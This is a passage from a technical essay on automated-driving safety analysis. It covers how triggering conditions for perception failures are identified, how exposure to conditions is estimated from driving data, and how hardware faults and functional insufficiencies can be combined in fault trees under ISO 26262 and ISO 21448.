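In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) at Tongji University in Shanghai start from the physics of the sensors instead of recorded misses. They use two ontologies, which are structured catalogues of concepts and the relations between them. The first covers sources of trouble, including things the car must respond to, such as pedestrians, things it should ignore, such as leaves, and changes to the surroundings, such as rain or low light. The second divides perception into stages, which for a lidar run from sending out the laser pulse to classifying and tracking an object.

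The analyst combines each property of a source with each stage, assumes the worst plausible case and notes the effect. For example, combining an obstacle's surface material with the reflection of the laser gives the case of a carton that reflects very little light. The catalogue also includes relations between sources, so the analyst can find cases such as a pedestrian whose legs are hidden behind traffic barrels. The analyst then ranks the conditions by how likely and how critical they are.

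Xing and colleagues applied this to a Level 3 road sweeper with one camera and two lidars. They drew 87 triggering conditions from seven sources and tested 20 of them on a campus road. Fifteen caused unintended behaviour, which was risky in eight cases. In two of those eight tests, the safety driver had to prevent a collision, once when there were water droplets on the lidar and once when a thin rod stuck out into the road. In the other six, the camera failed to recognise a pedestrian, for example one who was squatting. The lidar detected the person as a static obstacle, so the sweeper tried to steer around them instead of stopping.

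The group chose the 20 conditions as typical examples, so the results don't show how many of the other 67 are dangerous. They also don't provide error rates for a fault tree, which would require many trials of each condition. The method combines its concepts systematically, but it cannot generate a condition from a source that is missing from the catalogue.

### Expert workshops and disengagement records

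Zhu asked 16 developers and test engineers to analyse ten scenes from a drive through Hamburg. For each hazardous manoeuvre, such as an unnecessary stop, they considered how each element of the scene could mislead part of the system. They found 122 triggering conditions, including remnants of yellow lane markings and parked vehicles with open doors. Only 15 came up in more than one scene. In the last workshop, participants found 20 conditions by analysing one scene and 43 in a short session without any scene, so working from concrete scenes was not obviously a faster way to find them.

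Zhu also built software to reconstruct 146 disengagements from test drives by Volkswagen prototypes in Hamburg. It turns the ten seconds around each disengagement into a simulator scenario, correcting implausible object sizes and classes and removing phantom objects and irrelevant traffic. In ten test cases, the software reduced the number of objects from between 39 and 163 to between 4 and 11 while keeping every relevant one.

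This process produces scenarios, but a developer still has to work out which condition caused the problem. Zhu suggests running the driving software in the reconstructed scenario. If it fails again, the cause is probably in planning; otherwise, it is probably in perception. Zhu could not try this because the prototypes' software was no longer available. The reconstruction also omits any road user that the detector never reported, and these misses matter most for the braking tree.

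Experts can suggest triggering conditions such as a thin rod or an open door before a car encounters them, but they can't say how often these occur or whether a particular detector will fail. A data search starts from a detector's actual errors and can estimate their frequency, but only for conditions that appear in the recordings and that somebody has labelled. The Bosch study relied on experts to interpret the flagged scenes, so it was prone to some of the same oversights. Designed experiments like BMW's can fill gaps in the data, but only for conditions that engineers already suspect.

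### How many surprises are left?

Koopman (2018) uses two hypothetical examples to explain why finding and fixing triggering conditions may not be enough. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, but there are 100 kinds of surprise in the first example and 100,000 in the second. The table extends the examples by assuming that surprises occur at random and that developers perfectly fix every kind they see during a billion miles of testing.

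| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of the same kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during the test | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | practically all | about 1% |
| Kinds seen exactly once | practically none | about 990 |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

According to the heavy-tail argument, many very rare surprises can together account for most of the risk. If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand fixes make the car only 1% safer. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of the argument, says that a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. Koopman puts a question mark after the claim that real roads have a heavy tail, and the examples do not show whether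 they do.

A test record can help to tell the two cases apart, because surprises keep repeating in the first and hardly ever do in the second. Good-Turing estimation, a statistical method for estimating the probability of things not yet observed, uses this difference. If surprises of kind i occur at random at a constant rate λᵢ, the expected number of kinds seen exactly once in a test of length T is

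Σ λᵢT · e^(−λᵢT),

and the expected rate of surprises from kinds not yet seen is

Σ λᵢ · e^(−λᵢT).

The second expression is the first divided by T. An engineer can therefore estimate the rate of unseen surprises by dividing the number of kinds seen only once by the length of the test. In Koopman's second example, this gives 990 per billion miles, or one every 1.01 million miles, which matches the table.

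*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies the same idea to machine-learning systems and extends it to situations with too little data as well as none. It says engineers must first define what counts as a separate state, as biologists define species before counting them. Zhu's workshops show how much the estimate depends on that definition. Of the 122 conditions, 107 came up in a single scene. If the other 15 came up in two scenes each, 107 of the 137 findings were conditions found only once, and the method would give a 78% chance that the next finding is new. Zhu also sorted the conditions into eight broad groups, such as occlusion and road condition. Counting groups instead of conditions gives an estimate of zero, because every group came up in more than one scene. Neither figure estimates how often a car on the road would meet a new condition, because the findings came from experts looking for new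 ideas, not from a random sample of driving.

### Can "unknown conditions" have a number?

An analyst can defend a number for an "unknown conditions" event if it comes from representative driving with a fixed software version and a preset rule for deciding when two failures are of the same kind. Suppose the cars drive two million hours and six kinds of failure outside the tree each occur once. The estimated rate of failures of kinds not yet seen is then 6 / 2,000,000 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This excludes failures that nobody noticed and those caused by anything that appears on the roads only after the test, such as a new type of vehicle. A value chosen by judgement, like the 10% in Gansch and Adee's example, is not an estimate, but it can show how much the result depends on unknown conditions.

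Very low failure rates are still impractical to demonstrate by testing. It would take 120 million hours without a new kind of failure to show, with 95% confidence, that unknown conditions cause failures no more often than the pedestrian tree's top event occurs. Testing the top event directly would take just as long, so breaking it down into basic events saves no testing for unknown conditions. The analyst could reduce the hours by placing the unknown event under the camera and relying on the radar as a second safeguard, but that assumes that a condition nobody has identified affects only the camera.

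## How often does a car meet the triggering conditions?

Engineers can search recorded driving for each listed triggering condition, such as fog, rain or a cut-in, and count how often it occurs. The cut-set formula of the environment fault tree requires this frequency, called the exposure, for every condition in the product.

### Rates, shares and classes

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) allows exposure to be expressed as a rate, such as once per hour, or as a share of driving time, such as 1%. A share suits conditions that last, such as rain, and a rate suits events that are over in seconds, such as a cut-in. Multiplying the rate by the average duration gives the share. For example, a car that passes through two tunnels an hour, each for 30 seconds, spends 1.7% of its time in tunnels.

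Some wording in ISO 21448 fits neither form. Putze and colleagues quote a note in the standard about the "probability of encountering triggering conditions during the operating phase". Taken literally, this probability is close to 1 for almost any condition, since a car in use for ten years will eventually meet fog, for example.

ISO 26262 asks only for a class. Besides E0, for situations too unlikely to consider, an annex describes four:

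| Class | Share of operating time | Frequency for a typical driver |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Not specified | Less than once a year |
| E2 | Under 1% | A few times a year |
| E3 | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more |
| E4 | Over 10% | Almost every drive |

The consultancy Kugler Maag recommends using the share of driving time for faults that take effect immediately, such as headlights failing at night. Frequency suits faults that stay hidden until a particular situation arises, such as an airbag that would not fire in a crash. Engineers often assume 400 hours of driving a year, so 1% of driving time is four hours a year, and once a month is 0.03 times per hour of driving.

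Many teams look up the exposure class in the VDA (2023) situation catalogue, where experts assigned the classes after evaluating various data sources. The catalogue covers ordinary cars but not taxis, so its classes may not suit driverless taxi services. An event that a private driver encounters four times in 400 hours belongs in E2 by frequency, but a robotaxi on the road for 4,000 hours a year would encounter it 40 times.

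Even with the catalogue, raters disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). Under ISO 26262, they should choose the higher class if there is reasonable doubt. This is sensible for setting an ASIL, but a class is too coarse for a fault tree because two independent E3 conditions could coincide in anything from 0.01% to 1% of driving time.

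### Counting scenarios in recorded driving

Engineers can replace the class with a number by using naturalistic driving data, which are recordings of people driving as they normally would, without instructions. They first need to define the condition in a way that software can check. For example, "visibility below 100 metres" works if an instrument in the car or beside the road measures visibility, but "poor visibility" is too vague.

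De Gelder and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, defined three traffic scenarios as combinations of tags. Software tags what each vehicle is doing, with a start and end time, and then searches for those combinations. In a cut-in, a vehicle changes lane and becomes the leading vehicle while doing so. A slower vehicle is one ahead driving at no more than 90% of the recording car's speed. A stricter limit, such as 80%, would lower the count even if traffic stayed the same.

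Their data came from one car with three radars and a camera. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route of urban roads, rural roads and motorways six times, producing 63 hours of recordings. The researchers set the route, so only the driving itself was naturalistic. The total distance and recording time imply an average speed of 95 km/h, which seems high for a route that includes urban roads. If the true number of hours was larger, all the rates below are too high.

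The simplest confidence interval assumes that the hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. For N events in n hours, the standard error of the rate is then √N/n. The TNO group tested the Poisson assumption and rejected it for all three scenarios. Cut-ins, for instance, are more common on motorways than on rural roads, and the driver and the time of day may matter too.

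De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?*, instead use the variation between hours. If mᵢ is the count in hour i, then

standard error² = Σ (mᵢ − N/n)² / (n(n − 1)).

| Scenario | Events in 63 hours | Events per hour | Standard error | Standard error if Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 1,300 | 20.6 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| Cut-in | 297 | 4.71 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
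| Approaching a slower vehicle | 291 | 4.62 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

For cut-ins, the 95% interval is 3.7 to 5.7 per hour, calculated as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The Poisson formula would give 4.2 to 5.3, about half as wide. Both intervals assume that the hours are independent. A statistical test found no significant dependence between neighbouring hours for the first two scenarios, but found some for slower vehicles. Each driver contributed only about three hours, so the calculation is worth repeating with one rate per driver.

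The next step is to reweight the result to the roads on which customers will use the system. Suppose, as an invented split, that 257 of the cut-ins happened in 40 hours on motorways and the other 40 in 23 hours elsewhere. The rates are then 6.43 and 1.74 per hour, with assumed standard errors of 0.66 and 0.33. If the fleet will spend 85% of its automated driving time on motorways, the calculation is:

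- rate: 0.85 × 6.43 + 0.15 × 1.74 = 5.7 per hour
- standard error: √((0.85 × 0.66)² + (0.15 × 0.33)²) = 0.56 per hour
- 95% interval: 4.6 to 6.8 per hour

The raw rate of 4.7 was therefore about a fifth too low for this fleet. Engineers can reweight by season and hour in the same way, but only if the recordings contain some driving in each group. The TNO drivers drove in daytime and good weather, so no weighting can produce a rate for cut-ins on winter nights. For the same reason, analysts can't use the zero-failure bound to put an upper limit on how often cars meet fog.

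For common scenarios, the crash probability adds more uncertainty to the estimated crash risk than the rate does. De Gelder and Op den Camp combined their rates with simulated crashes of a simple adaptive cruise control, with no driver who could step in. The uncertain rate accounted for about 7% of the variance in the estimated crash risk for braking vehicles and about 2% for the other two scenarios. Nearly all the rest came from the crash probability, which depends on a few extreme cases. For example, the estimated risk rose visibly when, shortly before the 37th hour, the car came up at 100 km/h behind a vehicle doing 41 km/h. Sixty-three hours can thus be enough to estimate how often vehicles cut in, but far too few to estimate how often they cut in dangerously close.

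### Where the hours come from

| Source | Strength | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumented cars | Detailed view of surrounding traffic | Few drivers, routes and seasons |
| Drones | Drivers don't know about the recording | Daylight, good weather, short stretches of road |
| Weather stations with traffic counts | Many years of data, including rare weather | Station may not match the road; no view of traffic behaviour |
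| Customer fleets | Many hours, in all seasons | One brand's customers; only what the cars detect and upload |

The best-known drone dataset is highD, recorded on German motorways. Weber, Eckstein and colleagues (2022) extracted more than 600,000 scenarios from it in *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn*, a report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. The dataset has 16 hours of footage, in which 110,000 vehicles covered a total of 44,500 km. Each vehicle is therefore filmed for about 400 metres, or 15 seconds at 100 km/h. At that speed the footage contains about 445 vehicle-hours, seven times as many as the TNO recordings, and it is a good source for the gaps and speeds at which people change lanes. But it covers only 16 hours of weather, because all the vehicles in a shot are in the same conditions, and drone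 crews usually choose fine days. Weber and colleagues list poor traction and restricted visibility among ten factors that make a scenario harder, but fair-weather footage can't be used to estimate how common they are.

For weather, *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception components, suggests using the records of weather bureaus, and for the colours and shapes of vehicles, sales statistics. The analyst has to weight weather records by traffic:

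share of driving in rain = Σ Vₕ · Rₕ / Σ Vₕ,

where Vₕ is the amount of traffic in hour h, and Rₕ is 1 if it rained in that hour and 0 if not. Suppose it rains in 10% of night hours and 5% of daytime hours, with nights making up half of all hours but only 15% of traffic. Rain then affects 5.75% of driving, although it falls 7.5% of the time.

Traffic counters record vehicles rather than driving time, so they understate the share of time spent in bad weather, when people drive more slowly. If traffic is 10% slower in rain, 5% of the distance becomes 5.5% of the time. *Bridging Data-Driven and Knowledge-Driven Approaches for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2023) notes that heavy fog or rain may also restrict motorway use. Weather stations don't measure spray, and they may stand several kilometres from the road, so they can miss fog in a valley.

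Customer fleets collect far more hours of driving than any research project, and BMW used such data to derive the rate of hazardous scenarios for its Level 3 system. But if a fleet uploads only short clips around hard braking, the data lack the total driving hours needed to calculate a rate. The cars may also fail to detect the condition that engineers want to count. A camera that detects fog from its own images could miss some of the fog that blinds it, so the fleet's count is worth comparing with weather records. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes labelling each segment of a fleet's logs with the driving behaviour and conditions. Engineers could then measure exposure with a database query, but the paper leaves this to future work.

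### Conditions that come together

The TNO group also simulated weak braking, as on a slippery road, and found that it raised the injury risk from vehicles braking ahead about 50-fold. If roads were slippery for 2% of driving time, that 2% would contribute about as much of this risk as all other driving. This assumes that vehicles ahead brake as often and as hard on slippery roads as on dry ones. De Gelder and colleagues warn that this kind of independence assumption may be difficult to justify.

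Weather conditions depend on each other even more strongly. In a made-up example of 1,000 hours of driving, it rains for 60 hours, it is dark for 250 and the road is slippery for 100. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.15%, or 1.5 hours in which all three coincide. But rain makes roads slippery, and in this example it falls disproportionately at night, so all three actually coincide for 22 hours, about fifteen times as long.

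A direct count needs no assumption about how the conditions depend on each other, but few recorded hours meet all of them. If the 22 hours came from five rainy nights of similar length, the sample size is closer to five than to 22. The exact 95% interval for a Poisson count of five is 1.6 to 11.7, so the true share could be from 0.7% to 5%. Adding a fourth condition, such as a lorry throwing up spray ahead, might leave data from only one night.

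To stretch the data, an analyst can extend the conditional shares used for fog and darkness in the environment fault tree to three conditions:

P(rain) · P(dark if rain) · P(slippery if rain) = 0.06 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 2.2%.

Decades of weather and traffic records can supply the first two factors, so the test car only has to measure how often rain makes the road slippery. This still assumes that a wet road is equally slippery by day and by night, but that is far easier to defend than assuming that rain and slippery roads are independent.

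Continuous quantities, such as rainfall, visibility, speed and distance, require a fitted joint distribution. The TNO group used kernel density estimation, which places a bell curve on each recorded scenario and adds up the curves. With little data, the curves have to be wide, so they assign too much probability to extreme scenarios. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest this is one reason their estimated crash probabilities fell as they added hours of data.

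A copula separates the problem into two parts. The analyst fits a distribution Fⱼ to each quantity alone and then a function C that describes how their percentiles move together:

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)).

Werling and colleagues use the common Gaussian copula, which describes the dependence between quantities with correlations. It makes extremes nearly independent, which is a weakness for safety analysis because cloudbursts and very poor visibility tend to occur together. With a correlation of 0.5, when one quantity is in its top 5%, the other is too in 24% of cases. For the top 0.1%, this falls to about 5%.

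*Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (2025) tests a more flexible model that combines several Gaussian patterns of dependence. In principle, it can represent one pattern for free-flowing traffic and another for congestion. The study compared it with a Gaussian copula and an ordinary Gaussian mixture on about 18 million real driving scenarios, and judged it promising for more accurate risk estimates. The dataset is far larger than TNO's 1,888 scenarios, but any fitted model still has to extrapolate to combinations that nobody recorded. Physical knowledge can exclude some of these combinations. *Bridging Data-Driven and Knowledge-Driven Approaches for Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, for example, rules out dense fog in strong wind. Such rules don't determine how often the remaining combinations occur.

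### Exposure that the system changes

A manufacturer can reduce exposure to rain by excluding rain from the operational design domain, but some exposure remains because the system has to notice the rain and then hand over or stop. Suppose the 60 hours of rain in the 1,000 invented hours came in 240 showers of 15 minutes. If the system takes one minute to stop driving and fails to recognise 2% of the showers, it still drives in rain for about five hours, or 0.5% of its driving time instead of 6%. The error rate for those hours needs separate measurement, since the system may also detect cars badly in rain that it fails to recognise.

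The exclusion also changes other exposures. Of the 100 slippery hours, 54 were rainy. The other 46, when roads were still wet after a shower or covered in ice, make up about 5% of the 940 hours without rain. An analyst who kept the original 10% would overstate the exposure to slippery roads, and one who assumed that roads are slippery only when it rains would leave it out.

Automated cars also drive differently from the people in the recordings. A car that keeps a longer gap experiences more cut-ins, though it has more room at each one. A car that never exceeds 100 km/h catches up with fewer slow vehicles. The TNO simulations account for this only partly. When the vehicle ahead brakes, the simulated cruise control starts from its own following distance, but the gaps at cut-ins are taken from human driving.

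Engineers can sort the recordings by the gap that drivers kept and use the cut-in rate for the gap the system will keep. This is better than using the overall rate, but drivers may leave long gaps mostly on quiet roads, where few vehicles cut in anyway. Engineers can measure the rate directly by driving a prototype, but they have to measure it again if developers later change the following distance.

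## Can hardware faults and functional insufficiencies share one tree?

The pedestrian tree already includes both a failed camera, which falls under ISO 26262, and a detector that misses people in glare, which falls under ISO 21448. A manufacturer could instead draw a separate tree for each standard.

The main argument for a single tree is that a pedestrian suffers the same injury whether a hardware fault or a functional insufficiency causes it. ISO (2022) accepts this in the introduction to ISO 21448, which says that an acceptable level of safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both kinds of hazard. Analysts therefore have to consider the two together.

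Separate trees can also miss combinations of hardware faults and functional insufficiencies. In a tree for ISO 26262, an analyst might assume that a working radar detects the pedestrian, so a dead camera does no harm. In a tree for ISO 21448, the analyst might assume that the camera works. Neither tree would then contain the cut set in which the camera is dead and the working radar misses the pedestrian. This cut set contributes only 10⁻⁹ to the pedestrian tree, because self-tests find a dead camera within hours. If a camera fault with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour went undetected by the self-tests for 5,000 hours, its probability would reach 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the cut set would contribute 5 × 10⁻⁷, as much as the whole original tree.

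A component can also be left out of the analysis because of its rating. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Under ISO 26262, unintended activation required only ordinary quality management, since the driver remains responsible for the car. The ISO 21448 analysis gave the same grades for severity and controllability (S2 and C2), but under that standard they required an assessment of the remaining risk. The cause of the unintended activation was perception software that could mistake an unsuitable road for a suitable one.

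The argument against a single tree is that hardware faults and functional insufficiencies need different remedies, which is also the reason ISO gives for having a separate standard. A second camera of the same type protects against a camera failure but does little against glare, which may require more training data, another type of sensor or a narrower operational design domain.

Scheduling also contributed to the split. According to Automotive IQ's *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, the material in ISO 21448 was originally meant to be Part 14 of ISO 26262. It became a separate document after its scope and complexity delayed the revision.

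Hardware faults and functional insufficiencies have different remedies, so it makes sense to label them in the tree and assign them to different engineers. But that difference is a weak reason to calculate their risks separately, because neither result would include the cut sets that combine the two.

### Component fault and deficiency trees

In 2022, the engineering company Siemens published a method for labelling events in this way. It builds on component fault trees, which date from 2003 and contain the same information as an ordinary fault tree but divide it into a smaller tree for each component. A component's output failure modes are the errors it can pass on, such as a missing object, and its input failure modes are the errors it can receive. Gates connect the output failure modes to the input failure modes and to basic events inside the component. Engineers join the small trees along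 the system's connections and can reuse a camera's tree in the next car.

Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (2023), describes the extended version, called a Component Fault and Deficiency Tree. It adds deficiencies and mitigation measures to the basic events. A deficiency is a functional insufficiency together with the triggering condition that activates it, such as "detector misses pedestrians in glare". A US patent on the method, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), shows how the parts fit together in a learned component. In outline, with F for failure, D for deficiency and M for mitigation:

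```
Component passes on a wrong output
└─ AND
   ├─ M  runtime robustness check does not catch the error
   └─ OR
      ├─ F  internal hardware failure
      └─ D  deficiency of the learned algorithm
```

The patent labels the mitigation event "runtime robustness detection", but the AND gate gives the right result only if the event means that the check fails. The event's place in the tree also depends on which errors the check can catch. Suppose hardware failures occur at 10⁻⁸ per hour, deficiencies cause errors at 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the check catches 90% of both. The component then passes on errors at 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the check runs on the same chip and catches none of the hardware failures, the rate is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the mitigation event belongs below the OR gate, joined by an AND gate to the deficiency alone.

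### A toy rover with a pedestrian detector

Siemens tried the method on the PANORover, a remote-controlled toy vehicle that Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck describe in *PANORover* (2021). The rover brakes or slows down by itself when it detects an obstacle, overriding the driver if necessary. It has a front camera and short-range distance sensors, which were infrared in 2021 and ultrasonic in the 2023 account. A YOLO neural network, from a widely used family of fast object detectors, detects pedestrians in the camera images. Sensor fusion software then combines these detections with the measured distances.

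The team considered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. They drew a small tree for each component in the rover's design model, working from the actuators back to the sensors. A much simplified tree for the collision hazard might look like this:

```
Rover does not brake for a pedestrian
└─ OR
   ├─ F  motor control fails
   ├─ D  fusion software discards a correct detection
   └─ AND
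      ├─ Distance sensors report nothing
      │  └─ OR
      │     ├─ F  sensors are dead
      │     └─ D  soft clothing returns too weak an echo
      └─ Camera channel reports nothing
         └─ OR
            ├─ F  camera is dead
            └─ D  YOLO misses the pedestrian
```

One of its minimal cut sets combines failed distance sensors with a YOLO miss, a kind of combination that separate trees can leave out. However, the AND gate is valid only at close range. Zeller and colleagues note that the infrared sensors can hardly detect more distant objects, which is partly why the rover has a camera. If the rover is moving too fast to stop within the range of its distance sensors, a YOLO miss alone is enough to cause the hazard.

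The rover analysis was purely qualitative. The team used minimal cut sets to find places where a mitigation measure was missing. Zeller reports that different experts could draw the trees for different components and then join them. Zeller acknowledges that no approach for quantifying deficiencies was available yet, and suggests Bayesian networks as a possibility. The patent says that analysts can assign probabilities to deficiencies and apply the usual algorithms, but analysts still have to find those probabilities.

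Zeller also questions whether one event should always represent both the insufficiency and its triggering condition. Combining them can make the calculated probability far too low. Suppose there is fog in 1% of encounters, and a camera and a lidar each independently miss one pedestrian in ten in fog. If "camera misses in fog" and "lidar misses in fog" are modeled as deficiencies, each has a probability of 10⁻³, and an AND gate multiplies them to 10⁻⁶. But both deficiencies involve the same fog, so the correct value is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. Under the patent's method, analysts can declare common cause deficiencies to account for this dependence. Drawing fog as a separate condition, as in the environment fault tree, makes the shared cause harder to overlook.

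### What became of the method

Siemens planned to use deficiency trees to assess a learned detector for obstacles on the track in safe.trAIn, a project on driverless regional trains that ran from 2022 to 2024. However, the project's lessons-learned paper, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, does not mention deficiency trees. It bases the safety argument on a list of 22 concerns about AI, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. For each relevant concern, the team derives verifiable requirements, with numerical thresholds where possible.

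This list covers problems that are hard to place in a fault tree, such as poor documentation, but it doesn't show which combinations of problems lead to an accident. Zeller and Schnitzer also report that the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four of the concerns: the gap between synthetic and real data, unreliability in rare cases, uncertainty, and changes in the data over time. Rare cases and uncertainty are also the main obstacles to assigning a probability to a deficiency, so the project does not appear to have filled the gap that Zeller identified in 2023.

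Other researchers have proposed alternatives to ordinary fault trees. Gansch and colleagues, who cite the deficiency tree, use causal networks, which can represent fog as a shared cause. *SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) argues that neither fault trees nor Bayesian networks handle interrelated conditions well. It proposes fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "visibility is poor" can be partly true.

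### The Ottawa thesis and its probabilities

In the University of Ottawa thesis, Dai converts fault trees into Bayesian networks by making each event a node and each gate a table of conditional probabilities. The analyst can then work backwards from an observed failure to its likely causes. The method is sound, but the numbers in both case studies are weak.

The fault tree in the first study has a collision as its top event and 29 basic events, including dead sensors, missed objects, slow decisions, bad weather and cyberattacks. Dai limits their total failure rate to 100 FIT, the ASIL B target for random hardware faults, and acknowledges that applying this target to software and other causes is only notional. Dai then assigns random failure rates to the basic events within this limit and repeats the analysis about ten times. The main result is that perception contributes most to the risk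 of collision, with 46.06 of the 100 FIT.

The way Dai drew the tree largely explains this result. Eighteen of the basic events can each cause a collision alone, and their average rates are all between 4.4 and 6.6 FIT. Eight of the 18, or 44%, belong to perception, and their rates total 46.06 FIT. If Dai had divided perception into four such events instead of eight, its share would probably have been much smaller. The rates may illustrate a failure budget, but they are not evidence about what makes automated cars crash.

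This tree also has a problem with units. It gives weather a rate of 4.48 FIT, or one event in about 25,000 years of continuous driving. That is far too low for bad weather itself, so the figure must be the rate of collisions caused by weather, which the analysis was supposed to calculate.

In the second study, the top event is a failure to detect an object. Dai estimated some of the probabilities by running PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data, on the public driving dataset KITTI, and took the rest from the literature and expert judgement. Given that detection has failed, the probability of occlusion rises from 49.5% to 58.7%, and that of weather from 37.8% to 45.8%. Dai concludes that these two factors contribute most to the failure.

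The results are hard to reconcile with a usable detector. If an event E is always enough to cause the top event T, then

P(E | T) = P(E) / P(T), so P(T) = P(E) / P(E | T).

In Dai's fault tree, every basic event except the camera and lidar errors is enough by itself to make detection fail. If this also holds in the network, the figures for occlusion imply that detection fails in 0.495 / 0.587 = 84% of cases. The figures for missed objects, which rise from 12.8% to 17.3%, imply 74%. These rates are probably so high because the tree treats occlusion and bad weather as failures. An inhibit gate would have combined each condition with the much smaller probability that the detector fails under it.

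Occlusion and weather also rank highest mainly because they were the most common to begin with. Their probabilities rise by about a fifth when detection fails, compared with about a third for missed objects. Dai accepts that the expert estimates are subjective and recommends refining them with real driving data.

### Adding a rate to a probability

A combined calculation needs the same unit for every term. Suppose the hardware of a braking system fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, which just reaches the ASIL D limit. The car has to detect a pedestrian in its path once every ten hours and misses one in a million. Adding 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ would be meaningless, because one is a rate per hour and the other a probability per encounter. The conversion is:

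- hardware faults: 10⁻⁸ per hour
- missed detections: 0.1 encounters per hour × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ per hour
- total: 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The insufficiency therefore contributes ten times as much as the hardware. Halving the hardware failure rate would reduce the total by less than 5%, while halving the miss probability would reduce it by 45%. The larger term is also much harder to verify, because the clean-test formula would require 30 million hours of driving without a miss.

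The result depends heavily on where the car drives. In a city centre with ten such encounters an hour, missed detections would contribute 10⁻⁵ per hour, a thousand times as much as the hardware. On a motorway with one encounter every 1,000 hours, they would contribute 10⁻⁹ per hour, a tenth as much as the hardware.

The duration of a fault also matters. The detector's misses are separate events, but a dead sensor may miss every pedestrian until somebody notices. A hardware fault that stays hidden for 100 hours affects ten encounters on average, so the hardware contributes 10⁻⁸ × 10 = 10⁻⁷ missed encounters per hour, as many as the detector. If a self-test finds the fault and stops the car within a minute, the chance of meeting a pedestrian in that minute is only about one in 600.

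Once the total is converted from missed encounters to injuries, the relevant limit is the manufacturer's risk acceptance criterion, not the ASIL D hardware target.

### Hardware faults that change what the network detects

Some events are both hardware faults and functional insufficiencies. The accelerator chip that runs a neural network stores millions of learned numbers called weights, and radiation or an electrical disturbance can flip a single bit in one of them. In a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit changes it by one part in eight million. Many flips have no visible effect, but others may make the network miss pedestrians while still producing plausible object lists, with no sign of a fault.

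A bit flip is a random hardware fault, but the harm still depends on the scene, because a damaged network may detect most pedestrians and miss those in dark clothing. If q is the probability that the fault is present during an encounter, and m₀ and m₁ are the miss probabilities without and with it, then

P(miss) = (1 − q) · m₀ + q · m₁.

Suppose harmful bit flips in the network's weights occur at 10⁻⁸ per hour and raise the miss probability from one in a million (m₀) to one in ten. If the computer reloads the weights every ten hours, a flip lasts five hours on average, so the probability q that a flip is present is 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the overall miss probability rises by 0.5%. If the flip affects the permanent copy of the weights and lasts 1,000 hours on average, q is 10⁻⁵ and the overall miss probability doubles. Error-correcting memory and regular checksum comparisons of the weights reduce q,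 while retraining the network mainly reduces m₀.

Testing the network on its target hardware does not necessarily cover this. In safe.trAIn, for example, Zeller and Schnitzer propose dealing with AI-related hardware issues by running the function on that hardware and showing that it responds fast enough, but a network with a corrupted weight would normally respond just as fast.

The same formula covers dirt on a sensor. If the camera's lens is dirty in 10% of encounters with glare, and the miss probability in glare is 1% with a clean lens and 10% with a dirty one, the average is 1.9%. This nearly doubles the probability of the glare cut set in the pedestrian tree and raises the top event from 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 6.8 × 10⁻⁷. The share of dirty lenses has to come from encounters in glare, because winter brings both low sun and salt spray. A miss probability measured on ordinary, partly dirty cars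 already includes the effect, so adding it again would count it twice.

A lens may become hazy over several years without ever failing a self-test. A constant failure rate can't describe this gradual ageing because there is no distinct moment of failure. A miss probability measured on new cars would be too low for old ones. The analyst can use a separate miss probability for each age group, weighted by its share of the fleet, or set a haze limit at which the car must request a repair.

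ISO 21448 allows for such mixed events because its description of a scene can include the state of the car itself, such as its tyre pressure or failed parts. An analyst can therefore treat a corrupted weight or a hazy lens as part of a triggering condition and connect it to the detector through an inhibit gate.

### Why ASIL decomposition breaks down

ASIL decomposition splits a requirement between two independent channels. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A. Each channel must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. Decomposition relaxes the rigour of development for each channel, but not the target for random hardware faults for the whole function.

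This works well for a brake pedal with two position sensors. Either sensor can detect braking, so the function is lost only if both malfunction. Cameras and radars do not meet the condition so easily. If the requirement is to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, neither channel of the pedestrian tree meets it even when all its parts work, because the camera misses one pedestrian in 100 in glare and the radar misses one in 1,000.

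Developing both channels to ASIL B does not change these numbers. The ratings also don't measure how often both channels miss the same person. In the earlier example of pedestrians partly hidden by parked vans, these shared misses made the top event about forty times as likely.

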